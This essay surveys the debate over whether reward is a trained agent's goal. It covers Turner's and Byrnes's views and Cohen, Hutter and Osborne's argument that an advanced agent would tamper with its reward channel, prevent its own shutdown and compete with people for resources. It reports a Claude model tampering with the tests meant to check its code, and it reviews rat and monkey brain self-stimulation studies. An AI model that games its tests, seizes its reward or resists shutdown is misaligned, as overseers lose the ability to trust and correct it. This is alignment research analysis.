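Turner argues that nothing in the definition of reward makes it the agent's target. Textbooks often present it as the target, and Turner quotes a well-known survey in which the agent's job is to find a policy that maximizes reinforcement. He used to believe this too. He later described questioning the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio after a talk whose slides, as he understood them, said that reinforcement learning produces reward maximization. By his account, Bengio was incredulous that he disagreed. A reader suggested that the two had misunderstood each other, since Bengio might have meant that training searches for a policy with the highest reward, while Turner meant that the resulting policy need not seek reward. Turner thought Bengio had been talking about the trained policies.

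Turner is right about this claim. The textbook sentence describes the problem that engineers set for the algorithm, and it leaves open whether the trained robot has the same aim. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a post from May 2023, points out that the people who design the training methods do try to maximize reward.

Turner also claims that reward functions don't express goals at all. He thinks most practitioners read a reward of 10 as meaning that a tidy room is worth 10, when they should read it as part of a schedule for building habits. Designers sometimes use reward that way. They might give the robot 1 point for each bag it picks up, because a robot that never happens to reach the can would otherwise learn nothing, even though picking up a bag has no value to them in itself. The policy-gradient formula also fits his reading, because a reward of 10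 changes a robot that usually gets 4 but not one that usually gets 10, although both rooms are equally tidy.

Much of the argument over this claim was about wording. *Risks from Learned Optimization* is a 2019 paper on how a trained system can end up with a different objective from the one used to train it. One of its co-authors replied under Turner's essay that the paper already contained the basic point. The co-author said that although the paper called the reward function an "objective", its whole account of deceptive AI depended on the idea that training only strengthens what is already in the network. Turner compared calling the reward function an "objective" to calling a blue cake red.

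The claim fits a brain-like learner less well, because such a learner compares plans using a value function that estimates future reward. Its reward function does therefore supply a scale of better and worse, at least for things the learner has tried.

The remaining claim is a prediction that trained agents will not *mainly* pursue reward. Turner expects them to have weaker, secondary values concerning reward, because he thinks they will form thoughts about reward only after thoughts about things like trash. He says he holds this model weakly.

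Only observation can settle a prediction like that, and in 2022 the discussion drew mostly on evidence about people. Turner writes that some people value reward strongly and many value it a little, and he calls this the strongest remaining evidence for the opposing view. He makes the evidence look stronger in a footnote, where he guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure were the same as reward, that choice would fit his own definition of a reward optimizer, at least where pizza is concerned. He doesn't think the two are the same, but he admits that he doesn't know how they are related.

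Christiano thought people were poor evidence either way, because human brains do a lot besides search for reward. His examples were wanting one's children to succeed and fearing death. Byrnes agreed that the brain's reward function isn't the only influence on what people want, but he considered it an outsized one, and he thought it already included things like hunger, sex and friendship.

The prediction is also ambiguous. A commenter on *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* listed three ambiguities, which together give eight possible claims. The prediction could be that the AI won't maximize the number it receives, or that it won't maximize anything like the rule its designers wrote. "Maximize" could mean explicitly wanting something or only behaving as if one did. And the prediction could cover current AIs or AIs of any size. The commenter took Turner to be saying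 mainly that no AI, however large, will behave as if it were maximizing the number, for example by rewriting its own reward code to output the biggest number it can. The post's author was willing to say this of systems up to about human level, but not necessarily beyond.

Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others. For example, a robot that hides trash under the sofa behaves as if it wants to satisfy the designers' rule, but it might never overwrite the reward number in its memory.

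The same post has a thought experiment about the difference between wanting a score and behaving as if one did. Aliens capture a human and train them to predict alien text. After every wrong answer, the aliens operate on the human's brain to make the right answer more likely next time. One day the instructor leaves the answer key in view. The human copies from it, with a few deliberate mistakes to avoid suspicion, and earns a nearly perfect score. The human doesn't care about the score and only wants the surgery to stop. As the commenter objected, a captive arrives with values, whereas an AI at the start of training has none. But the story does show that we can't tell what an agent wants from a high score, even one it got by cheating.

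### Which learners the argument covers

In a 2023 note, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, although he had also considered a few model-based setups. In the essay, he expects the choice of setup to substantially affect which values develop. He had not analyzed language models that learn from a large body of text before reinforcement learning begins, but such prior knowledge became more important in his later thinking.

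The note fits badly with the pizza example. Seth Herd, answering *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), pointed out that people are model-based learners at least some of the time. If the essay covers only model-free learners, it leaves out both the diner and the brain-like AI that Byrnes has in mind. Herd accepts that reward isn't the target for some AI systems, but he expects the most worrying ones to pursue maximum reward even more than people do, unless their builders take great care to prevent it.

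Another answer to *When is reward ever the optimization target* questions whether this view holds even for model-free methods. Model-free training can produce a network that plans internally, and the answer says such a network has learned an algorithm whose target *is* reward. It cites evolution as an example, because evolution produced people who can plan even though it cannot plan itself.

Training could have this result. Suppose the robot works in a different house every day, and a different chore brings reward in each. It would do better by noticing which chores had brought reward that morning and planning to do more of them than by having a fixed liking for trash, so training would strengthen the habit of keeping track of reward. But the evolution example supports only half of the argument. It shows that a process without foresight can produce planners, though the planners it produced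 don't aim at genetic fitness, which was Turner's original point.

Turner's argument also has some support outside its stated scope, because the pizza example involves the same kind of credit assignment that Byrnes expects in a brain-like learner. The argument is weaker for a learner that already expects reward, whichever method trains it.

### What the essay's defenders defend

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, commented on the essay that he had once changed his mind in a similar way. He thought Turner had stated the point far too strongly and that fewer people were making the mistake than Turner believed. Turner replied that he had considered whether most alignment researchers already understood the point, but found this unlikely given what they kept saying.

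Olli Järviniemi was among those who said *Reward is not the optimization target* had corrected them. He reviewed the essay about a year later and ranked it among the best posts of 2022. He defended the modest claim that reward-seeking needs an argument and isn't true by definition. He then withdrew the review, partly because he wasn't familiar with the details of the training algorithms, and later reinstated it with a clarification. He wrote that reward-seeking behavior is fully compatible with the essay's main point and that he considers various forms of it very likely. His example was Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic language model that tampered with the tests meant to check its code. He was unsure how strategic such behavior would become.

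So this defender of the essay doesn't share its prediction. The restatement in the May 2023 post is similarly narrow: current training methods do *not necessarily* produce a system that acts to maximize its reward function. Byrnes proposed the same change in the essay's comments in 2022. He said he would have replaced "won't try to maximize reward" with "won't necessarily", and written about a narrower class of model-based learners that includes people.

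### How Byrnes fits the two views together

That change helps explain why Byrnes thinks he and Turner can both be right. A reader of *Reward button alignment* had compared the two accounts. In Turner's, the robot is rewarded as it puts trash away and comes to value doing that. In Byrnes's, the robot first learns to value the button press and then works to earn one, like someone who writes a book for the money. The reader concluded that the first kind of robot would be safer to build. Byrnes agreed that it would be much better, but he thinks it is harder to build than the reader, and probably Turner, suppose.

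Byrnes thinks his argument and Turner's are both correct, because Turner says only that a learner won't necessarily want the button pressed, while Byrnes says only that designers can make it want this.

They are compatible as he states them. A robot devoted to its button also wouldn't refute Turner's prediction about the reward signal. But many robots would fit neither description exactly. Suppose nobody has reset the robot's value function, and it watches the person press the button after every bag. Turner's essay suggests that it will care mainly about trash. The learning rule in Byrnes's account would lead it to value the press and the bag in the can almost equally, as long as presses kept following bags.

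## The view that a capable learner ends up wanting the reward itself

A robot that values the button press and the bag almost equally has mostly seen them together. Sooner or later the person makes a mistake and one occurs without the other, and the robot comes to put more value on whichever better predicts reward. If this went on long enough, and the robot tried everything it could do, its value function would predict reward perfectly, and a planner that followed it would in effect be pursuing reward.

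The pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue argues this way and concludes that a learner with unlimited time in a finite environment would want only reward. Byrnes accepts this argument but doubts that a real learner would try everything. Others expect a capable learner to want reward much sooner, either because it plans by predicting reward or because it has good reason to experiment on its own reward channel.

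### What convergence requires

Mathematicians have proved convergence for simple learners. Suppose a learner keeps a finite table with a separate value for every action in every situation. Q-learning, a standard temporal-difference method, will settle on the correct values if the learner goes on trying every action in every situation without end, and if its learning rate α shrinks at the right pace:

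Σ α = ∞ and Σ α² < ∞

The learner can correct any starting value, however wrong, because the rates add up to infinity. Its corrections also eventually become small enough for chance variations in reward to average out, because the squares of the rates add up to a finite number. Learning rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both requirements.

A brain-like learner spreads value over concepts instead of storing it in such a table, and no general proof covers learners of that kind. The proofs therefore indicate the direction in which learning pushes the value function, but they don't guarantee that it will converge.

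The requirement to try everything matters more. Suppose the robot has never shorted the wire, and its value function gives "wire shorted" a score of 3 and tidying a score of 9. The 3 may be badly wrong, but the planner always chooses tidying, so the robot never has the experience that would correct it.

Now suppose the robot knocks something against the wall and shorts the wire by accident, and the circuit registers a fresh press at every moment. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true value of this situation is

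10 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × 10 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100

At the first moment, δ = 10 + 0.9 × 3 − 3 = 9.7. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value rises from 3 to 3.97. After seven such moments, the value passes 9, and the planner starts to rank a shorted wire above a tidy room.

Engineers often make learners act at random some of the time so that they discover things. If the robot acts at random once in every 100 decisions, and shorting the wire is one of ten available actions, it will short the wire about once in every 1,000 decisions.

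### Charged batteries or reward

Even after a robot's learning has fully converged, it might be impossible to tell what the robot wants. For example, a robot might get a reward of 1 for every minute its battery gauge reads above 80%, in a building where only charging affects the gauge. After exploring the whole building, it visits the charger at the best possible times. A robot that wanted charged batteries and a robot that wanted reward would both do this, and their value functions could be identical.

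Suppose the building also contains a magnet that makes the gauge read full. If the robot has tried the magnet often enough, it will use it and charge its batteries only enough to keep running. It would be odd to say that this robot mainly wants charged batteries, although it might want a high gauge reading rather than the reward signal.

So convergence lets us predict what the robot will do with things it has already tried. Whether it wants charged batteries or reward makes a practical difference when it first finds a magnet, and the proofs don't cover that moment. They do imply that its preference for charged batteries won't last if it keeps trying magnets.

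### Learners that plan by predicted reward

Some AI systems choose by reward from the start, so they don't have to converge on doing so. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several answers, a separate model predicts the reward for each, and the system returns the answer with the highest predicted reward. AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, compared moves partly by playing out simulated games to the end and counting wins and losses.

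Systems like AlphaGo can fairly be said to optimize for reward, but unlike a brain-like learner, they can use the reward function, or a model of it, to score something that hasn't happened. AlphaGo also had no way to wirehead, since its model of the world contained a board and stones but no computer.

Herd, who worked on the neuroscience of decision-making, thinks people pursue reward too but do it badly. Most people say they would refuse to enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that gives its user a life of perfectly rewarding experiences. On Herd's account, people judge such an offer by imagining a few vivid outcomes and roughly averaging how good they seem. The grief of the family they would leave behind is vivid enough to outweigh everything else. A more capable reasoner would estimate future reward more accurately and would be more likely to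 enter the machine.

Another participant in that 2024 discussion doubted this, because many very capable people give up reward when it conflicts with what they care about most. Even if clever people turned out to be slightly more hedonistic, that wouldn't make reward their target, just as a liking for classical music among clever people wouldn't make classical music the target of musical taste. Herd admitted that he didn't know how to test his view on people. It is hard to see what choice would count against it, since any refusal of reward could be explained as the result of a bad estimate.

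In the same discussion, the writer Gwern Branwen illustrated how policy-gradient training could produce a planner. In his example, a network chooses between a left lever that gives a reward of 1 and a right lever that gives 0. A simple network with no memory learns to choose left. If someone then stops the training and swaps the rewards, the network keeps choosing left.

Suppose the network now has a memory and a record of its past rewards, and the levers are sometimes swapped during training. Its weights are then frozen so that it can't learn in the ordinary way. When the levers are next swapped, it chooses the wrong one perhaps five times, gets no reward, and abruptly changes to the other. Branwen concludes that this network's target is reward.

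The network tracks reward, but it may not want the reward signal. Once its weights are frozen, no learning algorithm receives that signal, and the network only reads a record of payouts. If somebody typed false payouts into the record, it would presumably follow them. Few people would say that a one-line rule wants anything, and Branwen also points out that one could replace the network: stay with the same lever if recent rewards add up to enough, and otherwise switch.

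Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests why training might favor a reward-like goal over many separate ones. If a robot has several jobs, for example, a single goal that applies to all of them gets reinforced in more circumstances than a goal specific to one. An AI might also seek reward only as a means to some further goal. If training never calls on the reasoning that connects the two, that reasoning could fade, leaving an AI that seeks reward for its own sake. The argument doesn't establish how large the effect would be.

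### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes the most detailed case for this view. It considers an idealized agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. People send the agent a large reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory, and the agent must work out what. It may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself. No observation can refute this, so the agent has a reason to interfere with how its reward reaches it.

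Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) had earlier reviewed related arguments that AIXI would seek power in order to intervene in its own reward. AIXI is a theoretical learner that considers every computable hypothesis about its world, and no real computer could run it.

The 2022 argument starts with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as reward. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter's article for general readers in The Conversation, explains that the agent's past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. To find out which one determines its reward, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, so the agent rejects the theory that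 its reward is the number on the box and starts trying to control what the camera sees.

No experiment with the box could count against the theory about the camera, because the agent receives whatever the camera records. In the case of the tidying robot, "reward comes from a tidy room" corresponds to the theory about the box, and "reward comes from current in the wire" corresponds to the theory about the camera.

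Michael Cohen states and defends six assumptions in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022). Four of them lead to the experiment, and the other two lead from there to catastrophe.

| What Cohen assumes | What follows |
|---|---|
| The agent thinks up explanations of its environment, including its reward, at least as well as a person would | It considers both the box and the camera |
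| It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them | It runs a test when the answer is worth more than the test costs |
| It has no large built-in bias against the camera explanation | It doesn't dismiss that explanation untested |
| A test is possible and cheap | It runs the test, and finds that the camera's number is what counts |
| With enough ways to act, an agent can probably achieve anything that theory doesn't rule out | Some way of taking lasting control of the camera probably exists |
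| An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game that can be won | People can't stop it |

A small calculation shows how the assumptions about testing combine. Suppose tidying brings the robot an average reward of 1 per minute, and a shorted wire would bring 10. The robot thinks there is a 1% chance that current in the wire is enough without a press. The test takes five minutes, so the robot loses 5 in reward by running it. If the test works, the robot gains an extra 9 for every minute it has left. With T minutes left, the expected gain is 0.01 × 9 × T, which exceeds 5 when T is more than about 56 minutes.

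So a robot that cares only about the next ten minutes won't run the test, and a robot that plans a day ahead will. If the robot thought the chance was one in a billion, it would run the test only if it planned more than a thousand years ahead. A robot that understands wiring would put the chance far above 1%.

Cohen accepts that the assumptions can fail, for example for an agent that has only ever seen chessboards. "The world is a chessboard and winning brings reward" is a much simpler theory than one that includes the Earth, a computer and a memory cell, so the agent might never take the more complicated theory seriously. It would also struggle to test that theory by moving pawns. But Cohen expects an AI that does useful work in the real world to know about computers and cameras anyway, so the more complicated theory would add little complexity to what it already knows.

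In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a host suggested training the agent out of the theory that reward is whatever the camera sees. The trainers could hold paper in front of the camera themselves and press a button to indicate that this reward doesn't count. Cohen answered that the agent could still believe a slightly modified theory, that reward is whatever the camera sees unless somebody has pressed the button. He thought it might be worth finding out whether many such complications could make the theory too unwieldy for the agent to consider.

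The hosts also asked why the agent wouldn't simply edit its own memory, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that people would notice and shut it down. An agent that wanted high reward for the next million years would have to prevent that first, whether it planned to control a camera, a wire or a memory cell. It could always use more energy to protect its reward from threats such as people and asteroids, so it would compete with humanity for energy. A short enough planning horizon would avoid this, because an experiment would use up too much of the time the agent cared about.

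Cohen put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 39% or more if people develop advanced AI, using figures he meant to be optimistic. He attributed only 10 of the remaining 61 percentage points to the possibility that every dangerous agent would break at least one of his assumptions, and most of the rest to the possibility that people would prevent anyone from running such agents.

### Does the agent treat reward as news about its goal?

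Cohen and colleagues' agent is built to treat reward as evidence about what its goal is. When it discovers that current in the wire is enough to bring reward, it learns that it should have been pursuing that current all along. Byrnes's robot would add the same fact about the wire to its world-model, but its value function might still favor the button.

Cohen argues that a highly capable agent would have to be one that tries to maximize reward. He gives the example of an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to use the early rounds to work out what raises the score, then act on what it has learned. Cohen considers this the same as deliberately trying to maximize reward. Since the strategy works so well in new situations, he expects the agent to try it outside the games too.

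This was part of his reply to Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*. Cohen thinks an agent could play superb chess while caring only about winning, but that no agent could be extremely good at getting reward in general without trying to. In the podcast interview he added that some of the dispute is about words. He would say an agent believes reward comes from winning at chess, while others would say it just wants to win.

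One reader objected that an agent could work out where reward comes from without making reward its goal. A monk, for example, can realize that taking narcotics would feel better than any meditation and would change his goals, yet still refuse them. Cohen replied that the agent's deeper reasons don't matter. If Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, we could predict his arrest without knowing why he wanted to go in. Likewise, if an agent tries to maximize its reward, we can predict what follows without knowing why it does so.

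That reply works only if the agent is trying to maximize reward in the situation that matters. Another reader pointed out that someone who loves video games usually doesn't want a high score that comes from cheating. They learn from the score and work hard to raise it, but they aim for something like "the score I would get by playing properly". In games where nobody can cheat, this player behaves exactly like one who wants the number itself. Cohen's example therefore shows that a versatile agent must *learn* from reward, but not whether training would produce the player who wants the number or the one who wants to earn it properly.

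To explain why people don't spend their lives maximizing dopamine, Cohen argued that many human desires are innate, such as sexual attraction that begins before any sexual experience. He suspected that people also have instincts that cancel the appeal of shortcuts to reward. For example, most people find it disgusting to chew food and spit it out when they are already full. He accused Turner's side of treating the brain as a pure reinforcement learner. A reader replied that Cohen had misunderstood, since Turner's side also accounts for reward circuits hard-coded by genes and for learning by prediction.

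If Cohen is right about these instincts, we can't infer much about the tidying robot from how people behave. People's protections against shortcuts evolved over a long time, while the robot has one short reward function and no such protection unless someone builds it in.

### The button and the wire

In 2025 a commenter raised a similar worry with Byrnes. The commenter suggested that a very simple agent might enjoy watching videos of someone pressing the button, while a somewhat smarter one would care about the real button. An agent slightly smarter than that would realize that a wire runs from the button to its own reward circuit, and would turn its attention there. The commenter asked how engineers could stop the agent at the right level, and called the approach "awfully delicate".

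Byrnes doesn't think intelligence shifts an agent's goals from the button to the reward itself in this way. When the robot considers opening the wall, it judges the plan using its current value function. If that function rates presses of the real button above everything else, shorting the wire would look bad for two reasons: it would break the button, and it would leave the robot no longer caring about the button. Byrnes says this isn't a mistake the robot would correct by learning more, because it concerns what the robot wants, not what it believes. He remarks that he considers himself fairly smart and still doesn't want to take highly addictive drugs.

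He does agree that wireheading is an "attractor", a state that a learner tends to stay in once it gets there. After shorting the wire once, the robot would want to do it again. But he argues that the robot must first decide whether to short the wire, and its value function hasn't yet changed when it makes that decision.

The commenter drew the opposite lesson from drugs. He or she argued that people avoid cocaine because evolution did much of their learning for them and gave them an attachment to the real world, which an agent that learned only from its own rewards would lack. Byrnes answered that evolution works partly through reward. For example, people have an innate fear of heights because falls killed so many of our ancestors, and from that fear they learn many flexible ways to avoid cliffs.

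Byrnes's reply shows that a robot could understand the wire and consistently leave it alone, depending on the values it already has. If the robot's learning first assigned all the credit to the button, the thought of current in the wire has no appeal. If the robot instead values the button and the circuit at about 5 each, a normal press scores 10 because it involves both, while shorting the wire involves only the circuit and scores 5, minus any dislike of breaking the button.

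This second robot would choose a normal press over a short, but it might not have that choice. On a quiet afternoon, with the person away and nothing to do worth more than about 1 or 2, it could well short the wire. After that, the value of a shorted wire would climb toward 100. In this way a weak wireheading drive could turn into a strong one unless the robot foresaw the change and wanted to avoid it. (People also disagree about whether learning how the circuit works could create a desire for the current by itself.)

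### Never trying it

People sometimes foresee such a change. Someone who has never smoked can decide never to start because they know that smoking would make them want to smoke. Byrnes calls this *deliberate incomplete exploration*, in which a learner avoids part of its environment because it expects experience there to change its desires. It is a form of goal preservation, in which an agent protects its current goals because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve them.

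The robot would preserve its goal through ordinary planning. It considers shorting the wire and predicts that it would then stop caring about the button, leading to a future with no more presses. Its present value function rates that future as bad, so it drops the plan. To do this, the robot needs a fairly accurate model of its own learning and has to care about events some way into the future. If its value function multiplied the value of a press by 0.9 for each moment of delay, a press 50 moments away would count for only about half a percent of an immediate one.

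Byrnes doubts that brains calculate discounted sums of this kind. He thinks an idea appeals to someone because of the concepts it brings to mind. For example, going to a candy store appeals because it brings eating candy to mind. A distant loss could then strongly deter the robot, as long as the robot thought of it. In either case, caring about the long term gives the robot a reason to protect its goals, but it also makes the experiment worth running for an agent like Cohen's.

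Goal preservation can't protect the robot from accidents that happen before it has any goals. A newly reset robot in Byrnes's setup has a value function of zero, so it has no objection to leaning on the button, chewing the wire or doing anything else. In the example above, seven moments with a shorted wire were enough to cause such an accident. Byrnes's condition that the robot understand the world before the first press would help a little, since a robot that understands addiction can recognize the danger. But it has no reason to care about that danger until the button has gained some value. Designers would have to keep the wire out of reach until then.

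The robot also can't avoid the person's mistakes. The pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue says he has managed to avoid nicotine, but an AI in training will certainly encounter many wrong rewards just by doing its job. He argues that it will therefore form a concept of whatever actually leads to reward, and that this concept will become more attractive at the expense of the rest. He compares this to someone who won't eat a brownie they know is poisoned, despite a lifetime of delicious brownies, because they understand what made the others good.

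However, human mistakes and equipment faults teach the robot different things. When the person presses the button for a room with trash under the sofa, the robot learns that the press matters more than the trash. It doesn't learn whether the current matters more than the press, because both happened. Only a faulty button or an accidental short would teach it that. So a careless person with reliable equipment could make the robot care less about tidying without making it care more about the signal.

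Some changes are too gradual for the AI to notice. The pessimist thinks it is much harder for an AI to avoid exploring within its own mind than to avoid an action like smoking. Suppose an AI says things because it believes them, and is rewarded for saying them. Sooner or later it will say something it only 95% believes and get the same reward. Then it will try 90%, and so on. No single step looks like taking up a drug, so the AI never notices anything to refuse. The reward function responds only to what the AI says, and over time the value function comes to do the same, so the AI's reasons for saying it can drift.

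The optimist replies that the result needn't be a disaster. People like to feel good, but that doesn't mean they would kill someone for a slightly more comfortable chair, because they care about other things too. This argument is reassuring about a learner with several strong desires, but much less so about a robot whose designers have removed every source of reward except the button.

### Enough learning but not too much

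Byrnes's position therefore faces a dilemma. The robot acquires goals only as learning brings its value function closer to a prediction of reward, so without some convergence it wouldn't care about the button at all. But if the convergence were complete, it would short the wire. He needs the robot to learn enough to acquire the intended goal and then avoid the experiences that would replace it.

Learning more slowly wouldn't solve this. At a learning rate of 0.5, which lets a few presses create the desire for the button, two moments with a shorted wire would raise its value from 3 to about 12.5. A lower rate would give the designers longer to notice an accident, but the robot would also need more presses to acquire its goal.

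Designers could instead switch learning off once the robot wanted the right thing. Shorting the wire would then no longer change what the robot wanted, and Cohen agrees that an agent that has stopped learning can't carry out the experiment he describes. But the robot could also no longer learn that other red buttons don't bring reward, which is how Byrnes expects it to correct its mistakes. Cohen doesn't expect many developers to switch learning off without a good reason, because he thinks continual learning will be extremely useful for advanced agents, and essential for some tasks.

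## How strongly animals and people want direct brain stimulation

After a few moments with a shorted wire, the robot would value the short far above a tidy room. Nobody has built that robot, but scientists have been putting wires into brains since the 1950s. In a *self-stimulation* experiment, an animal or person presses a lever or button that sends current (or light, in newer work) into their own brain. The press brings no food, water or anything else of use, so these experiments give some idea of how far direct reward can displace other aims.

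### The first rats

The work began when James Olds, a psychologist then at McGill University, noticed that a rat kept returning to the spot in an open field where it had received current through an electrode deep in its brain. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, a review of the field, the researchers quickly built an apparatus that let the rat trigger the current itself, and it worked hard to do so. They never confirmed where the electrode's tip lay, but an X-ray suggested it was in or near the septal area, toward the front of the brain. Olds and his colleague Peter Milner published the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954). In an article excerpted on HedWeb's *James Olds*, Olds later recalled that the first rat pressed about once every five seconds.

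Other rats pressed much faster. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes a small box with a pedal in front of its only opening, so a rat stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour just by looking out. The rat soon pressed it five times an hour or less if it did nothing. When the pedal delivered current to a rewarding site, the rate depended on where the electrode was.

| Position of the electrode | Presses per hour |
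|---|---|
| Tegmentum, in the midbrain | Up to 7,000 |
| Rear of the hypothalamus | Often about 5,000 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Preoptic area, farther forward | Up to about 3,000 |
| Front of the forebrain | About 200 |

The highest press counts are partly due to the apparatus. Each press gave at most half a second of current, so a rat that wanted current all the time had to keep pressing. To measure how much the rats wanted it, Olds put a lever at each end of a box with an electrified floor between them. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, and then had to cross the floor to get three more at the other. Well-fed rats endured much more painful shocks for stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured for a meal. Olds estimated that in some cases the drive for stimulation was at least twice as strong as a day's hunger.

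He also wondered whether being in a small box caused some compulsion in the rats, so he had hungry rats run a maze, some for food and some for stimulation. The rats that ran for stimulation took more than 100 seconds on their first run of the first day. Their first run took about 50 seconds on the second day, 30 on the third and 12 on the fourth. They had received no current since the day before, so they must have remembered that the end of the maze was worth reaching.

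### Whether rats starve for it

Olds left some rats in the box for a day or two at a time. Those with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed the lever for as long as they physically could, which partly fits the popular story that rats will press until they starve. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes farther forward had enough much sooner. One with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had 24 hours.

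In 1965, Routtenberg and Lindy reported that some rats starved themselves when they had to choose between eating and pressing for brain stimulation. The rats faced this choice during their only chance to eat each day, Shizgal explains in *On the neural computation of utility*, a review of self-stimulation research. The detailed results here come from a summary quoted on Skeptics Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Ten of the rats had electrodes aimed at a bundle of nerve fibers that runs through the hypothalamus. Six of them spent most of the session stimulating themselves, essentially ignored the food, and starved. The other four kept their weight, as did every rat with an electrode in the septal area.

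The story has a real basis, but the effect depends on the feeding schedule and on where the electrode is placed. Brain stimulation may not be necessary for it. The same discussion mentions experiments from the 1950s and early 1960s in which rats on restricted food had access to an activity wheel, and a surprisingly large share of them died. Perhaps a rat divides its time badly when it can eat only during one short period each day and has something absorbing to do instead.

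Bodily need alone is a weak motive. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes rats that could press a bar to send nutrients straight into their stomachs. In some studies they didn't press it, and in others they earned only about 30% of the calories they would normally eat. Hungry rats walked slowly toward a place where milk would reach their stomachs directly, but ran to a place where they could taste it. If rats work mainly for signals that usually accompany nourishment, that would help explain why a hungry rat would pass up food for brain stimulation, which can supply a strong signal without any nourishment.

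In a newer experiment, *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, researchers stimulated the same fiber bundle in rats continuously for up to six weeks. The rats lost weight at first, steadied within one to three weeks, and then gained weight. This shows that stimulation doesn't destroy a rat's appetite for long. The experiment is supposed to refute the starvation story, but it is weak evidence about rats that have to leave the lever to eat, because these rats didn't control the current and could eat without giving any of it up.

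The number of presses required also matters. When rats can get food only by pressing a lever, and each portion takes more presses, they press more and eat about as much as before. Shizgal reports that when stimulation takes more presses, they work less for it. In this respect they treat stimulation as something they can do without. The same rat might therefore ignore food for stimulation that takes one press, but leave the lever alone when it takes fifty.

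### Offering something sweeter

Most of the early test boxes gave the animals nothing else worth doing. Shizgal and Kent Conover gave rats a choice between sugar water and stimulation of the hypothalamus, and varied the strength of the current. With a moderate current the rats chose the sugar water, although they had worked quite hard for the same current when nothing else was available. With a strong enough current they chose stimulation every time. Five of six rats also preferred sugar water and stimulation together to stimulation alone. The rats behaved as if they measured both rewards on a single scale and chose whichever was higher, which is roughly how the planner in a brain-like learner uses its value function.

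In another laboratory, McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017) gave rats a choice between sugar pellets and brain stimulation at various frequencies (*Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*). The rats either clearly preferred the sugar or showed no preference, although in separate tests stimulation had kept them more engaged in the task than pellets had. An animal can evidently work steadily for direct brain stimulation without preferring it to an ordinary reward such as sugar.

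Shizgal describes two experiments in which thirsty rats chose brain stimulation over water if the experimenters had just given them some free stimulation, but otherwise chose water. So a rat partway through a long session at the lever may want more stimulation far more than it would after a break.

Cocaine is a useful comparison to direct brain stimulation because it raises dopamine in the brain's reward circuitry without any of the usual causes, such as food. Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, gave rats two levers. One delivered a dose of cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Each day the rats tried each lever twice and then chose between them eight times. As a group, they preferred the sweet water from the second day on, and 94% of the individual rats ended up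 preferring it.

The researchers then tried to shift the preference to cocaine by raising the dose sixfold, delaying the sweet water by up to 18 seconds, and requiring more presses for each reward. None of these changes reversed the preference. They also gave 11 rats access to cocaine for six hours a day for 18 days, and the rats' daily intake rose from about 7 milligrams to about 26. All 11 soon preferred the sweet water when they were offered the choice afterward.

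Lenoir and colleagues note that influential theories of addiction predicted the opposite, and the learning rule shows why. An ordinary reward stops adding value once the animal fully expects it. But suppose a drug acts on the prediction error itself and holds it at 10 however well the animal predicts the dose. With a learning rate of 0.1, every dose adds 1 to the drug's value, which reaches 10 after ten doses and 100 after a hundred, so the drug should eventually outrank every other reward. The rats' choices count against this simple version of the theory, but not against every version. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that the brain may dampen its response to excess dopamine, that sweetness may work partly through a different pathway, or that cocaine's unpleasant effects may make it less attractive.

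They also acknowledge that most earlier studies found the opposite in monkeys, which preferred high doses of cocaine to food, some even while losing a lot of weight. This may be because the food was usually dry and barely sweet, but monkeys might also be more susceptible to cocaine than rats are.

### Light instead of current

Electric current excites whatever cells lie near the tip of the electrode, including some that make stimulation unpleasant. *Optogenetics* is more selective. Researchers give chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, then use light from a thin fiber to make those neurons fire. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) did this with dopamine neurons in mice. The mice quickly learned to press a lever for light alone, and they didn't slow down as they would have with food once they were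 full. When the researchers changed the number of presses needed for each flash, the mice adjusted their pressing as if to keep the rate of flashes steady. That doesn't fit well with Shizgal's point about how much work a reward takes, unless the changes were too small to discourage the mice.

*Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques* describes a task in which monkeys chose between two pictures that predicted the same drink. One picture also predicted a burst of light that stimulated their dopamine neurons, and the monkeys' choices showed that they valued that picture more. A weak wireheading drive would have much the same effect on their choices.

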